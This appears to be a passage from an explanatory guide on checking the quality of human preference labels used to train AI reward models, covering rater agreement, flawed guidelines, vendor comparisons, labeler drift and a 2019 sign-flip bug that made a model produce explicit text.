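Two freelancers might both slip on 20% of comparisons. One follows the guidelines, while the other has realised that catching a serious mistake matters more than warmth. The developer would prefer the second, who matches its staff 80% of the time, compared with 74% for the first. But the first scores about 79% on the benchmark items and the second about 73%, so a vendor that requires 75% would keep the first and, given enough benchmark items, remove the second.

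Scale also sometimes compared its results with a few labels from OpenAI's researchers, which could have exposed a shared misreading. Ziegler and colleagues don't report whether the benchmark items rewarded copied text, which the raters favoured. The system could have reinforced that preference, but there is no evidence that it did.

Another weakness was that all the benchmark items came from the original model. As training changed the model's outputs, freelancers could have recognized the benchmark items and been careful only on those. The researchers' own quality check also covered only the original model's outputs, so it couldn't show how raters judged the trained model's outputs. Reference labels, like guidelines, need replacing as the model changes.

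Della Penna and Reid (2012) show in *Crowd & Prejudice* that the problem is general. They use game theory to analyse systems that try to identify uninformative workers without any trusted labels. If workers share a prejudice unrelated to the right answers, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone reports it and nobody gains by being the only one to answer differently. A small number of trusted labels is enough to rule out this equilibrium.

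Removing people for disagreeing with the majority also discards information about why they disagreed. *DynaSent* (2020), a paper presenting a sentiment dataset, describes removing workers who disagreed with the majority on more than 80% of the examples they labelled. The researchers admit they don't know the reasons, which could include inattention, a misunderstanding of the task or a different view. Their limit would not have removed someone who disagreed on only a tenth of items, but a vendor's limit may be much stricter.

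### Finding the cause

A random sample shows that something is wrong, but not what. The developer can learn more by sorting the comparisons into types, such as those where one output is much longer, refuses the request or misses a mistake, and collecting reference labels for each type. With ten equally common types and ten labels for each, this takes 100 labels instead of 370. If one type contains all the affected comparisons, there is an 88% chance that at most three of its ten labels will match the raters' choices. The chance of so few matches in any of the other nine types is under 1%.

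Low agreement on one type of comparison suggests a problem with the rule that covers it. If agreement is equally low on every type, the cause is more likely to be careless raters, careless staff or a difficult task. If it is low for only a few raters, but across all types, those raters need attention. The method depends on choosing types that match the problem. If the developer had sorted the comparisons only by topic, the missed mistakes might have been spread evenly across all ten types, and ten labels per type would have revealed very little.

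The developer can also check how often raters disagree on each type, which takes no staff time if several raters already judge the same items. This reveals rules that raters interpret differently, but not the bad rule about warmth, because raters agree on 68% of the affected comparisons, the same rate as on all the others.

#### Asking for reasons

Raters' written reasons can help distinguish a guideline error from a rater error in a single comparison. One rater might write, "A is warmer, although it misses the wrong company name." Another might write, "Both are accurate, and A is warmer." Both chose A, but the first followed a bad guideline and the second overlooked the mistake.

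Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking people to describe what is wrong with an output rather than choose the best one. Two raters may disagree about which problem is most important but still accept that the other has found a real one. That makes it easier to recognise a rater who isn't reading carefully.

Giving reasons takes raters time, so collecting them for a sample of labels is enough. Pradhan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which workers justified their answers and then reconsidered them after reading an opposing argument. Accuracy rose, but spending the same money on more labels raised it further. That comparison favours extra labels when errors are random, but extra labels can't correct a guideline error.

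Measuring agreement conflicts with letting raters ask questions. When a project uses agreement to check quality, Tseng and colleagues advise telling annotators not to discuss items or ask managers for guidance beyond the guidelines. This keeps their judgements independent, but it also stops them from raising the questions that would be the easiest way to find a guideline error. The developer can do both if the software records a rater's choice before letting them ask about the item.

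#### Comparing vendors

Sending the same comparisons to two vendors helps show where a misreading came from. If both vendors' raters agree with the developer's staff 74% of the time and disagree with them on the same type of comparison, the fault is probably in the guidelines that both received. If one vendor's raters agree with the staff 80% of the time and the other's only 74%, the second vendor's training notes or supervisors are a more likely source.

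The developer can look for this difference without any reference labels. When only one vendor has taught the bad rule, raters from different vendors agree on about 64% of comparisons, while raters from the same vendor agree on 68%. On the affected comparisons, raters from different vendors agree only 32% of the time. But the developer learns only that the vendors read a rule differently, and its own staff must decide which reading is right. This method also can't detect a misreading that both vendors share.

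#### Repeating comparisons over time

Raters may also change how they judge over time, which Stiennon and colleagues call "labeler drift". To detect it, they put comparisons between an early model's summaries and human-written summaries in most batches. How often raters preferred each kind stayed roughly constant.

This material needs to stay the same, because otherwise a developer can't tell whether the raters or the outputs have changed. In an earlier version of the 2019 project, raters scored each output from 1 to 10, and their scores drifted as they got used to the changing model's outputs.

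If every rater's judgments change on the day a new version of the guidelines takes effect, the new wording is probably the cause. A change at a single vendor suggests that its supervisors have started teaching something different, while a change in a single rater may come from fatigue or carelessness. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that prolonged stress or distressing material could also shift the preferences of many raters in the same direction, and that checks based on agreement between raters would miss the shift. This is still a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, but a developer that sees a gradual change at one vendor should ask about workloads as well as guidelines.

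Showing the same comparison to the same rater twice tests whether the rater is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found one person who had scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Such a rater has no settled view of the item, and changing the guidelines is unlikely to give them one. A rater who repeats the same wrong choice may be following a bad rule or their own misreading of one, and the developer has to ask them which.

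#### Testing the suspected rule

A small group of raters in direct contact with the developer is the easiest to ask, and it should include some of the vendor's ordinary raters. The developer can ask them to explain a few choices on the suspected type of comparison, then rewrite the rule with their help.

One group of new raters can then try the old wording and another the new, as after a pilot. If agreement with staff on the affected comparisons is 20% with the old wording and close to 80% with the new, the old wording caused the problem. If agreement stays low with the new wording, the next step is to ask raters to state the rule in their own words. Raters who can't need a clearer rule. If they can state it but still choose differently, they may be unable to spot the relevant feature, such as a legal mistake in a contract, or they may have noticed something the staff missed. The staff should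 therefore check their reference labels before correcting anyone.

### The reversed reward

Some failures come from neither the guidelines nor the raters. During the 2019 project, a change to OpenAI's code reversed the sign of the reward in a run meant to teach a model to continue stories in a happy tone, so training favoured the outputs that the reward model scored lowest. A reversed reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty that keeps the model close to ordinary language, and with both reversed the model produced fluent text.

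Ziegler and colleagues told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive. A bug in the training code reversed the sign of the reward, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage was. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They describe the result as "maximally bad output".

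Checks on the preference data could not have caught this, because the error was not in the data. The reward model had learned what raters disliked, and the reversed sign caused training to reward it. But anyone who read a few of the new outputs would have known at once that something was wrong.

Ziegler and colleagues propose letting any rater stop a training run that is going wrong, an idea modelled on the "Andon cord" that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. This only works if raters see new outputs while the model is training. When developers collect judgements in batches between rounds of training, as OpenAI did in 2020, a rater could only prevent the next round, because the one that caused the damage would already be over.

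Raters also need a way to report that every output is unacceptable. In 2019, Scale's system returned only the rater's choice of the best of four, so a rater given four explicit passages would still have had to pick one. If the report goes only to the vendor, a team lead may have to decide in the middle of the night whether to wake the client, and could hold the report back like any other question. It would be safer for the report to pause training automatically until someone at the developer has read the outputs. If it was a false alarm, the developer would lose a few hours of computing time and could resume the run from where it stopped.
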